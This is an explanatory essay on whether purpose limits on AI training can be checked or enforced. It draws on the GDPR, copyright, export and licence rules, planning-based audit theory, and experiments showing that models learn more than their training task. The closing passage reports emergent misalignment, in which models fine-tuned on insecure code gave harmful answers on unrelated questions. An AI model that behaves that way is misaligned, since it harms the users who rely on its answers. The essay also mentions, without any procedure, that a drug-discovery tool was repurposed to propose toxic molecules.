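# Can purpose limitations on AI training be verified or enforced?

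## Rules that limit what AI may be trained for

Purpose limitation is the rule that data, or a model built from data, may be used only for a stated purpose or purposes compatible with it. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) find the rule among the American Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973, under which people must have a way to stop information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Data protection statutes in the European Union, China, South Africa and California now contain versions of it. Copyright law, export controls and the licences attached to datasets and AI models contain similar limits, though lawmakers and licensors wrote them for other reasons.

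AI developers can fall under all of these rules. They typically gather data that other people collected or made for something else, and they produce a model file that anyone with a copy can run for any purpose. It is therefore unclear whether a purpose stated at the start still limits how the trained model is used, and whether an outsider could tell.

### What training produces

The AI models discussed here consist of weights, which are numbers (often billions of them), and a fixed procedure for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting file of weights determines how the model behaves, but it contains no list of the training examples and no entry stating the purpose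 of the training.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. It usually costs a small fraction of the original training, and anyone who holds the weights can do it, even if they had no part in that training. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can do many tasks that its developer did not individually choose. The models behind chatbots are familiar examples. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, gives the simpler example of a language model that a developer trains to identify the register of a text (formal, colloquial and so on) and that other people then use to draft speeches, summarise articles or learn French.

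### The depression detector

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine medical researchers who want to improve psychiatric diagnosis. Patients volunteer their medical records and recordings of their speech for this research. The researchers anonymize the data and train a model that detects depression from a person's voice. A company that builds software for evaluating job interviews then obtains the model. Because every applicant speaks in an interview, the company can screen them all for depression without asking about their health.

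The story is invented, but its parts are realistic. Researchers and firms are working on detecting psychiatric disorders from speech. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a large British store of volunteers' health data, which shared anonymised datasets with insurers.

Purpose drift is the use of data or a trained model for a purpose other than the declared one, whether the change was planned or gradual. The depression detector can drift by two routes. If the researchers sell or give the finished model to the software company, that is model reuse, which means using a model for something its developer did not train it for. If they hand over the anonymised recordings and the company trains its own model on them, that is data reuse, which means using data collected for one purpose to train a model for another. A rejected job applicant will not notice the difference, but a rule that blocks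 one route can leave the other open. Both can also happen together. A company that fine-tunes the hospital's weights on its own archive of interviews reuses both the model and the interviews, which applicants gave in order to get a job.

The declared purpose, the data, the capability and the use are four separate things. The declared purpose is the one a developer states to a regulator, data holder, licensor or the public, in this case better diagnosis. The data is the patients' speech and records. The capability is estimating depression from a voice, and to the extent that it works at all, it works on anybody's voice, including people who never gave data to anyone. The use is whatever someone does with the estimate, on a ward or in a recruitment office. In model reuse, the data, the weights and the capability stay the same and only the use changes. A complete and accurate list of the training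 data would therefore be the same before and after, and so would the results of a test of what the model can do.

### Personal data: compatible and incompatible purposes

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) governs personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. It places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 5(1)(b) requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from processing it further in a way "incompatible with those purposes".

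The GDPR bars only new purposes that are "incompatible" with the original one, so a new purpose need not match the old. In *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) read the regulation as permitting some changes of purpose under narrow conditions. They also treat training, validating and applying a model as legally distinct stages, any of which may bring a change of purpose. For example, a shop that collected addresses to deliver parcels changes its purpose if it uses them to train a recommendation system.

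Unless consent or a specific law covers the new purpose, the controller has to work through Article 6(4), which lists five factors:

- any link between the original purposes and the new ones
- the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the people concerned and the controller
- the nature of the data, in particular whether it belongs to a specially protected category such as health, or concerns criminal convictions
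- the possible consequences of the new processing for the data subjects, i.e. the people whom the data describes
- safeguards, which may include encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)

The list is not exhaustive and does not rank the factors. Suppose the hospital's recordings still carried names when the software company asked for them. Most of the factors would count heavily against handing them over, because hiring has little to do with diagnosis, the patients were speaking to a hospital, and the data concerns health, which Article 9 protects separately. The factor on consequences may count for less, because it concerns the data subjects. At the training stage these are the patients, who may not be affected much, while the people who stand to lose are the job applicants, whose voices are not in the training set. The controller who wants the data is also the one who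 first weighs these factors, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier count among the main weaknesses of the test.

Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific or historical research, for statistics or for archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided the controller meets the conditions of Article 89(1). Article 89(1) requires safeguards, above all measures to keep the data to the minimum necessary. These may include pseudonymisation, and researchers who can do the work without identifying anyone must do it that way. The rule covers only reuse for the listed purposes, so a hospital may rely on it to turn treatment records into research data, but no one may rely on it to turn research data into a recruitment tool.

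These rules still leave a gap, which the safeguards help create, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Once the researchers have anonymised the recordings, as good practice and Article 89(1) both encourage, the regulation no longer holds anyone to the purpose for which the patients gave them. The same is true of the model's weights if they are anonymous too, which is disputed and depends on the model. The regulation applies again when the software company scores an applicant, because the score is personal data. But the relevant purpose is then the one for which the company recorded the applicant, and an applicant who refuses consent may no longer be considered. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that the law should bind the model itself to the purpose of its training data.

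General-purpose models are also hard to fit under the rule, because their developers cannot name a use in advance. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" can count as a specified purpose. CNIL accepts a declaration that names the type of model and the capabilities its developer can reasonably foresee, so the declared purpose is in effect a list of capabilities.

The GDPR may soon define scientific research for the first time, under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a proposed package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU instrument currently defines research in its operative provisions. The proposed definition includes technological development and allows for a commercial aim. Some members of the European Parliament want it to confirm that training and testing AI can be research, while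 others want it to exclude AI development entirely. If commercial training counted as research, a company could claim the research privilege for much of its data reuse. An April 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, would exempt research from any additional compatibility test.

On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU settled its negotiating position on changes to the GDPR. According to the German news site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position would let developers process personal data to build and run AI without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". They would still have to weigh their interest against that of the people concerned and respect a right to object. This change concerns the legal ground for processing, which is a separate requirement from a compatible purpose. The European Parliament expects to fix its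 own position in February 2027, and the 2016 wording stands until the institutions agree. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has since added an Article 8A on compatible purposes to its version.

### Copyright: mining for research and mining for anything

Training on books, articles or images involves copying them, and copying normally needs the rightholder's permission. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) makes two exceptions for text and data mining. It defines this broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The courts must decide how far that definition covers the training of generative models.

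Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightholders cannot opt out. The directive doesn't define "research", so the limit depends largely on its definition of a research organisation. This is a university, institute or similar body that operates without profit, puts all its profits back into research, or has a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. A body doesn't qualify if a company with "decisive influence" over it gets preferential access to the results. Much of the rule concerns who is copying, and an outsider can check a university's legal status far more easily than its intentions.

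Article 4 of the European Union's copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, and keep the copies as long as the mining requires, unless the rightholders have "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as a machine-readable notice for material online. *The New Copyright Directive*, a commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, interprets this as covering mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. A developer therefore does not have to declare any purpose beyond the mining itself, and is limited instead by the rightholder's reservation.

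Together, the two articles make an institution's research status valuable to others. Suppose the hospital group also wants a broadcaster's archive of recorded interviews, and the broadcaster has reserved its rights. If the group qualifies as a research organisation with lawful access, it may copy the archive under Article 3, although the recruitment software company may not do so under Article 4. Both articles concern "reproductions and extractions", meaning the copies, and neither restricts where the weights may go afterwards. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite an observation that technology companies now routinely make commercial use of datasets and models from universities and non-profits.

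### Exports: the buyer's intended end use

Something is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial or civilian ends and harmful or military ones. For example, a model that predicts the toxicity of molecules can help chemists discard dangerous drug candidates, but it could also help someone find a poison. Export control law regulates most dual-use goods, software and technology through lists of technical specifications. A listed item generally needs a licence, whatever the buyer wants it for.

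The lists are supplemented by catch-all rules that do depend on purpose. Article 4 of the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation requires an authorisation to export unlisted items if the authorities have informed the exporter that the items "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part" for certain uses. These include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who is aware of such an intention without having been informed must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. US export rules contain similar prohibitions that depend on what the exporter knows, or has reason to know, about the end use.

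Export controls make an exporter answer for someone else's plans, whereas the GDPR makes a controller answer for the purpose it declared itself. The exporter usually relies on an end-use statement signed by the buyer.

### Licences: research only, non-commercial only, listed uses only

A licence is a permission with conditions, which a rightholder can enforce through copyright, contract or both. Anyone who publishes a dataset or model weights can attach one, so the wording varies widely, but a few patterns recur.

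Some licences allow only research. The access terms of ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled photographs for computer vision, limit researchers to non-commercial research and education. Other licences restrict only commercial use. The non-commercial licences of Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences, permit uses "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Whether a use qualifies depends on its purpose, not on whether the user is a company or a university.

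Other rules list permitted or forbidden uses. A data holder may permit only one approved project. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which several developers have attached to published weights, instead list forbidden uses and require each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. Common versions forbid fully automated decisions that adversely affect a person's legal rights. If the hospital group had released its detector on those terms, the software company could argue that the ban didn't apply because a human recruiter makes the final choice, and that might well be a correct reading of the wording.

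### Who declares, who checks, who pays

| Rule | Who declares the purpose | What the rule forbids | Who may check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller, by the time it collects the data | Further processing of personal data for an incompatible purpose | National data protection authorities, with powers to demand information and enter premises | Orders to stop processing or erase data; fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
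| EU text and data mining exceptions | Under Article 3, the research organisation; under Article 4, nobody beyond the mining itself | Copying outside the terms of Article 3, or against a reservation under Article 4, without permission | Rightholders, mostly by going to court | Injunctions and damages under national law |
| Dual-use end-use rules | The buyer, usually in a statement to the exporter | Export for a prohibited end use without authorisation | Licensing and customs authorities, sometimes by visiting the buyer | Refusal or withdrawal of the authorisation; fines, and in many countries prison |
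| Dataset and model licences | The licensor sets the permitted purpose and the user accepts it | Any use outside the terms | The licensor, with whatever access the contract gives | Loss of the licence; a claim for infringement or breach of contract |

Verifying a purpose limit means finding out whether someone kept to it. Enforcing it means deterring or preventing breaches. Either can exist without the other. The hospital could enforce its limit without verifying what the software company does by never releasing the weights and keeping the recordings in a secure data environment, a controlled computing facility where approved researchers can analyse data but cannot take it out. Conversely, a journalist might prove that the company uses the hospital's model, but the patients might still have no claim under the GDPR because the weights are anonymous.

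The GDPR is meant to make verification easier by requiring the controller to be able to "demonstrate compliance" (Article 5(2)). In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) expected that companies would have to document what they do with data, and that these documents would serve as proof against them in a dispute. That is plausible if the controller keeps honest records and is covered by the regulation. Copyright law and licences help less with verification, since a rightholder may have to suspect a breach before any court will order the other side to disclose its files.

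A checker would also need to establish different facts for each route. For data reuse, the checker would need to establish whether the patients' recordings were in the company's training set. For model reuse, it would be whether the company's software runs the hospital's weights, or weights derived from them, and whether the result affects who gets the job. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe an insurer that builds the detector into a larger program for scoring risk, so that the program need never store or display an estimate of depression. A recruiter's software could do the same, and an inspector who saw only its final scores would have very little evidence that it used the detector.

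## Theory: what it would take to check a purpose

An inspector who could see every dataset the developer obtained, every training run and every sale of the model would still have to work out what the developer was trying to achieve. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) sets out when a record of actions can settle that question. It finds that a record can sometimes prove that someone did not act for the declared purpose, but can hardly ever prove that they did. The paper was written with hospital and office staff in mind, but its reasoning also applies to AI developers, because they too are pursuing a goal when they choose training data.

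### Purpose as part of a plan

Their main example is a physician who X-rays a patient and sends the image to a private practice he owns, which has a new technique for finding bone damage. American health privacy law lets him share the record for treatment. He says he needed a diagnosis, but the hospital's auditor suspects he wanted the fee.

Tschantz and colleagues define an action as being for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as fully as possible. Several earlier methods for enforcing purpose rules seem to have looked at results instead, which here would mean the auditor asking whether the referral helped the patient. Tschantz and colleagues reject this test because medical procedures can fail. A physician who honestly seeks a diagnosis is acting for treatment even if the specialist finds nothing.

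An online survey with 187 usable responses compared this definition with ordinary usage. Respondents read about a hospital case worker who shared a record with a specialist, under a rule that allowed sharing only for treatment. When the case worker had planned to treat the patient but the specialist failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the case worker had planned only to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the case worker had broken the rule and 24% said the case worker had obeyed it. The stories mentioned plans explicitly, which may have nudged respondents towards the answer the researchers expected.

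A plan can also contain steps that do nothing for its purpose. To find them, the auditor imagines removing one step and leaving the rest unchanged. If the plan would serve the purpose just as well, the step was redundant and so was not for that purpose. This test is weaker than requiring each step to be necessary. A physician did not need to make the referral if he could have ordered an MRI scan instead. The referral was still for diagnosis if the rest of his plan would not have produced a diagnosis without it.

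### The audit, step by step

To make this precise, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It has a set of states (such as "X-ray taken, image unclear"), a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It also has a reward r for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The purpose enters through the reward, which measures how well an action serves it. If a plan prescribes action a in state s, the value of the plan from there is

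V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

or the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states s′ that may follow. Someone who acts only for the purpose follows a plan with the highest possible value and no redundant steps.

In the hospital example, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician has to send it to his practice, whose test succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12 and everything else is worth 0. If the image is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12, while sending the image away first is worth only 12γ because of the delay. The audit then runs as follows:

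1. The auditor builds the model, with the declared purpose as the reward.
2. The program checks that the logged events could happen in the model at all.
3. It computes the highest value that anyone could achieve from each state.
4. For each logged action, it computes the value of taking that action and then continuing as well as possible. If this is lower than the highest achievable value, it reports a mismatch.
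5. It also reports any action whose value is zero or less, unless the action was simply to stop.

A log that shows a referral after a clear X-ray fails at step 4, so the physician was not planning for treatment alone. A referral after an unclear X-ray passes, but a physician who cared only about the fee would have sent that image too and left the same log. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". Some other purpose will nearly always fit the same actions, so they consider proving compliance "practically impossible".

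The logic reverses for a rule that forbids one purpose and allows the rest. If no one planning for profit would have taken the logged actions, the physician obeyed a rule against acting for profit. If someone planning for profit might have taken them, the auditor cannot prove whether the physician obeyed the rule. Tschantz and colleagues therefore advise auditors to focus on logs that fit a forbidden purpose and no allowed one.

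A reported mismatch may mean that the person had another purpose, but it may also mean that they understood the situation differently from the auditor or just chose badly. The researchers concede that their model assumes an unrealistically high standard of planning.

### The same audit on training data

In the depression detector example, the developer has declared diagnosis as the detector's only purpose. A model trained on voice recordings alone scores 0.80 on a test of diagnostic accuracy, and the developer can add the patients' employment records at a cost equivalent to 0.02 on the same scale. Both numbers are invented.

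Suppose the model still scores 0.80 with the added records. Its net value is then 0.78, so a developer planning only for diagnosis would have left the records out. If the log shows that the developer added them, either the developer made a mistake or diagnosis was not its only purpose.

Now suppose the records raise the score to 0.85. The net value is 0.83, so a developer planning for diagnosis would add them. A developer who meant to sell the model to recruiters would add them too, if they also helped predict who will leave a job. Both developers would produce the same log and the same weights, so no one could tell the developers apart by analyzing the log or the weights.

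In this second case the audit also wrongly reports a developer who leaves the records out, since 0.80 is less than 0.83. That developer may have wanted to protect the patients' privacy, in line with the GDPR's data minimisation rule, but because the reward counts only diagnostic accuracy, the audit treats leaving the records out as a failure to pursue diagnosis. The auditor could add a penalty for intrusion, but would then have to decide how large it should be.

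Tschantz and colleagues think it matters little that an audit can't confirm a purpose, because anyone who passes has at least acted as someone obeying the rule would. That seems right for the physician, whose patient got the best available test whatever the physician's motive. It is less reassuring for AI training, because the developer still has the weights after passing the audit and can sell them to a recruiter a year later. The sale is a separate action, and a log that ends with training won't include it.

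The audit also depends on knowing what would have happened otherwise. A hospital auditor has to estimate this, but an auditor with access to the training data could find out by training the model with and without the employment records. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, treating the purpose as a performance target and searching for data that a developer could remove while still meeting it. On a bank's marketing dataset covering 11,162 customers, keeping 18.75% of the data lowered accuracy by 2%, and keeping 6.25% lowered it by 5%.

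So plenty of data may contribute little to a declared purpose. But 2% is still a gain, and on the planning account any data whose benefit outweighs its cost belongs in the plan. A regulator would have to decide how small a gain must be to count as none. Ganesh and colleagues also used a simple statistical model for the bank data, and retraining a large general-purpose model to test each doubtful dataset would be far more expensive.

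### Making the record more informative

*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a follow-up by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, considers people who may see information but may not use it for a certain purpose. In its example, an advertising network has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. One advertisement is worth 9 when a woman sees it and 3 when a man does, a second has the reverse values, and a third is worth 7 for everyone. If half the visitors are women, a network that ignores gender expects only 6 from either of the first two, so it should always show the third. If it shows women the first and men the second, it has probably used their gender.

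But the audit has a loophole. Suppose the third advertisement comes in two equally good versions. The network could use gender for a purpose other than marketing by showing one version to women and the other to men. The audit would not detect this, because both choices are optimal for marketing.

Tschantz and colleagues suggest three ways to close the loophole if the auditor has some control over the situation. The auditor can ensure that only one plan is best, make looking up the protected information optional and burdensome, or require a commitment to one plan before anyone sees the information. The last seems the most practical for AI training. Before the hospital released any recordings, the developer could file a list of datasets, a description of the model and the measure of success. An inspector could then compare the developer's work with the filing, without needing a theory of its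 motives. However, the filing would not show why the developer chose that plan, and a developer that intended to serve recruiters could file a plan that suits them.

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), an earlier version of the work, concludes more bluntly that organisations have good reason to ban conflicts of interest and separate duties, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient, because people can plausibly deny their ulterior motives. For example, a hospital might forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. A similar rule for the depression detector would keep the recordings away from any company that also sells recruitment software. An outsider could check much of that from ownership records, but the rule would also exclude companies that honestly wanted to improve diagnosis.

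### Biega and Finck's case for reviving the rule

Some commentators instead want to give up purpose limitation altogether. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) quotes the legal scholars Moerel and Prins, who wrote in 2016 that the principle "will have to be abandoned" because of big data and connected devices. Others argued that companies can only realise the value of large datasets by reusing them repeatedly for new purposes.

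Biega and Finck reply that developers need less data than this suggests. Studies of web search, translation, image recognition and recommendation all found diminishing returns from adding data, and removing noisy or irrelevant data can even improve a model. The risks the rule was meant to manage, such as intrusive inferences about people, also remain. This is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot work under the rule, but it is more about the quantity of data than its purpose, since a company can misuse a small dataset too.

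They also separate the rule's two parts, the duty to specify a purpose and the bar on incompatible reuse. They see the first as largely an exercise in "skilled legal drafting". A streaming company may not be able to rely on "improving user experience", which regulators have called too vague, but it could very likely write "provide personalized video recommendations" and carry on as before. The bar on incompatible reuse has more force because it limits what the company can do with the data once it has chosen a wording.

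To make compatibility measurable, Biega and Finck suggest tying each purpose to a performance metric and treating two purposes as compatible when their metrics are positively correlated. They imagine an outdoor shop that collected product ratings to recommend hiking gear. If the same ratings also improve its recommendations for hiking clothes, the shop could argue that the second use is compatible with the first.

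The test works less well for the depression detector. If depressed employees are more likely to take sick leave, recordings that improve diagnosis may also improve a recruiter's predictions, and the metrics would rise together. The correlation would then count in favour of the reuse that worries people. Biega and Finck warn about spurious correlations, but this one could be real. The objection to the recruiter's use is based on patients' expectations and the harm to applicants, which a performance metric does not measure.

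Biega and Finck are pessimistic about verification. Outsiders have "virtually no means of checking" whether a company's stated purposes match its practice, even though the policies are public and software can analyse their wording. It is also hard to check a company's claim to be doing research by looking at its structure. At Google, for instance, research scientists work in engineering teams and many develop products. Biega and Finck's argument therefore supports the view that developers could comply with purpose limitation, but gives outsiders little help in finding out whether they do.

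### Binding the model to a purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules that would bind the model itself. First, a developer may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Second, anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove what those purposes were, and must keep to them in both training and use. The second rule also covers anonymised data once training on it starts, so the hospital could no longer lift the purpose limit on the recordings by removing the patients' names.

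Before training, the developer would state the model's purpose and assess its other possible uses. If these included high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants, the developer would have to register the model in a public database, and a supervisory authority would decide whether the developer could publish the weights. The authority could instead require hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets approved users send queries. The stated purpose would bind anyone who later used, modified or republished the model.

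The best argument for this is that a model can affect people who are not in its training data. The patients can consent to research, but they cannot consent on behalf of every job applicant whose voice the model might one day assess. The applicants' rights give them little protection, because an individual breach is hard to prove and rarely reaches a court. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want the law to apply while the model is still only a potential threat. They add that volunteers will be more willing to give data for research if they can trust that it will be used only for research.

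The proposal would also make some of the auditor's work easier. A developer that could not document the origin of its data would be in breach, whatever its motives. The duty would continue after training, so it would cover a later sale to a recruiter, but the auditor would still have to find out about the sale. If the developer has published the weights, a recruiter can run them privately and leave no record that an authority could inspect. Hosted access would create a record of queries, but the developer would hold it, so it would be of little use if the developer itself had changed its purpose.

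### The objection from generality

Funta and Kohlenz's doubt about "machine learning" applies most strongly to general-purpose models, which seem to have no purpose specific enough to bind them.

The planning account makes the objection more precise. Tschantz and colleagues note that someone with several purposes is usually modelled by combining the rewards into a weighted average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dataset costs 0.05 and improves both diagnosis and the prediction of staff turnover by 0.03. A developer planning for only one of these tasks would leave the dataset out. A developer that declares "speech analysis" and counts both gains in full would add it, for a net gain of 0.01. With enough tasks in the sum, almost any dataset is worth its cost, so the audit cannot show that adding it was inconsistent with the declared purpose. The developer also chooses how much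 weight each task gets.

It is also hard to say which of several purposes an action was for. Tschantz and colleagues describe a traveller from Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He could drive to either one alone, but has to fly to both to attend both. He would not have taken either flight without both engagements, so a simple counterfactual test counts each flight as being for both, and the lecture's organisers might pay for his flight to New York. The researchers leave this problem unsolved. An auditor would face a much larger version of it with a developer that adds data to serve fifty tasks at once.

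One reply is to specify the purposes in more detail. Biega and Finck suggest that a company could state which function it wants to improve and how it will measure the improvement. For a general-purpose model, the list would be very long, and the developer would probably keep extending it.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's answer is to regulate the possible uses. They expect exceptionally large models to need registration because people can reuse them so widely. A developer that hosts its model could then admit some users and refuse others, even if the model could serve them all. This approach does not depend on whether training for a narrow purpose narrows what a model can do, which is a question for experiment. But someone must be able to reject a declared purpose such as "general assistance", which would exclude nobody. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier similarly want a supervisory authority to have a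 say in a system's purpose under the EU's AI Act, instead of leaving that to the provider.

A ban on named purposes would avoid having to define what a general-purpose model is for. Yahoo once promised not to use the contents of its customers' emails for marketing, and no one had to list every other possible use. On the planning account, an auditor can sometimes even confirm that a company has kept such a promise. But broad training data would be useful for nearly any forbidden purpose, so training records would not be enough, and the auditor would need records of how people used the model.

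A defender of purpose limitation can also accept that general-purpose models have no specific purpose and conclude that their developers should not use data collected for one. The patients gave their recordings for psychiatric research. On this view, a developer may train on them only if it can show that its model will be used only for that purpose, and its broad ambitions are no reason to relax the rule.

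This works for one hospital's recordings, but general-purpose models are trained on data from a huge number of sources, collected for different reasons. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's two definitions don't specify what a model may do when the purposes of its training data conflict. On a strict reading, it may do only what all of the sources allow, which could well be nothing. Some defenders of the rule may accept that result, but it would be hard to accept for anyone who thinks general-purpose models are worth having. A looser reading would allow any purpose compatible with the original ones. That would bring back the GDPR's compatibility test, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise for leaving so much to the developer's judgement.

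## Experiments on whether the training purpose limits what a model can do

A purpose limit would be much easier to check if training a model for one task left it unable to do others. An inspector could then test the model once instead of following every copy. Experiments since 2019 suggest that training for a narrow task rarely prevents a model from doing other tasks. Leaving certain data out of the training set can do so, within limits.

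### Narrow models that learned more than their task

The early evidence comes from small classifiers of images and text. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained one of them to tell men from women in about 23,000 photographs of faces. They then took the numbers that the network computes for each photograph just before its final answer, and trained another small model to guess the person's race from those numbers. It was right 62% of the time, while always guessing the commonest race would have been right 43% of the time. They call this overlearning, and found it in classifiers for quite different tasks:

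| What the model was for | Accuracy | What else its internal numbers revealed | Accuracy | Guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | 90.4% | Race | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Gender, from a face (another dataset) | 98.8% | Which of 500 people it was | 33.7% | 1.4% |
| Whether a scene is indoors | 91.4% | Which of 365 kinds of place it was | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Age of a tweet's author | 76.2% | Which of 151 authors wrote it | 38.5% | 6.9% |
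| Risk of death, from medical records | 84.3% | The patient's age band | 32.5% | 16.0% |

Gender and race were almost unrelated in the photographs, so correlation between them does not explain the result for race. Song and Shmatikov also trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, and the numbers it computed for new faces still revealed their race with 61 to 62% accuracy. An inspector with a complete list of that training data would have had no reason to expect this.

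They also fine-tuned the classifiers for the sensitive task, using new datasets between 2% and 10% of the original size. The face model was then 7 to 15 percentage points better at identifying people than a model trained from scratch on the same small dataset. For tweets, the advantage was 7 to 13 points. But the advantage depends on the task. Song and Shmatikov write that the reused models always did better, but by their own figures the medical model did slightly worse in three of five comparisons.

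Training a model to hide the sensitive attribute gave mixed results. For the indoor scenes, one method cut recognition of the kind of place from 31% to 2% and lowered accuracy on the main task by only 1.6 points. For the tweets, another method lowered accuracy on the main task, predicting age, by 18 points and barely affected recognition of the author. Such methods also need a list of what to hide, with examples of each item. Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning is intrinsic to some tasks, which seems right as long as the conclusion isn't extended to all tasks.

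Radiologists cannot normally tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but models can. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random member of the group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Predictions from body-mass index alone reached 0.55 and those from diagnoses 0.61, so neither explains much of the models' performance.

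Those models were trained to predict race, so they show only that the images contain that information. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported a test more relevant to purpose limits in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study. They trained a network to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its final layer with a new one trained to predict race. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. With a network trained to recognise individual patients, the AUCs were 0.83 to 0.90.

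This shows that someone could read race out of the disease detector with little effort, not that the detector used race in its diagnoses. A comparison with an untrained network would have helped show how much of that ability came from learning about disease. The journal version repeats the claim about clinical tasks but leaves the test for race out of its list of experiments.

It would be hard to remove information about race from the X-rays beforehand. When Banerjee and colleagues blanked out any one ninth of each image, models trained to predict race still reached an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91. Some single ninths were nearly enough on their own to predict race.

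In other cases the declared purpose requires the unwelcome ability. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, had software that steered its search for new medicines away from toxic molecules. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that the company made the software seek toxicity instead, to prepare a talk for an arms control conference. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody made any of them, so the toxicity of the previously unknown ones is only a prediction. A narrower training purpose would not have helped, because the software had to recognise toxicity in order to avoid it.

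### Why training does not stop at the purpose

Song and Shmatikov write a trained model as two functions. An encoder E turns the input x into a list of numbers, and a classifier C turns those numbers into an answer:

answer = C(E(x))

Training adjusts both E and C. It tends to keep any feature that lowers the error, such as a measure of jaw width, regardless of what else that feature could be used for. The declared purpose affects training only through the developer's choice of data and labels. Anyone who has the weights can later keep E, discard C and train a new classifier for another task, often with much less data than starting from scratch would require.

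To locate the shared features, Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained to recognise gender with networks trained to recognise race or identity. The lower layers, which process the image first, learned very similar features early in training. A gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people also ended up further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that more varied data causes networks to learn more general features.

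The depression detector would probably behave the same way. It might rely on pitch, pace and pauses, which also vary with age, accent and tiredness. A recruiter could keep the detector's encoder and train a new classifier on the company's records of who resigned.

Broad pre-training, the long first stage in which a general-purpose model learns from a huge range of data, makes the problem much larger. A language model learns to predict the next word in texts on nearly every subject, so features for medicine, law, programming and many other fields all lower its error. It may also need very little text to learn something about a subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

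Fine-tuning a general-purpose model for one purpose usually leaves its other abilities in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites earlier research that found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over what the model could already do. A model that a hospital fine-tunes to write discharge letters can therefore usually still do other tasks, even if it now tends to write discharge letters.

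### Behaviour that spreads beyond the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

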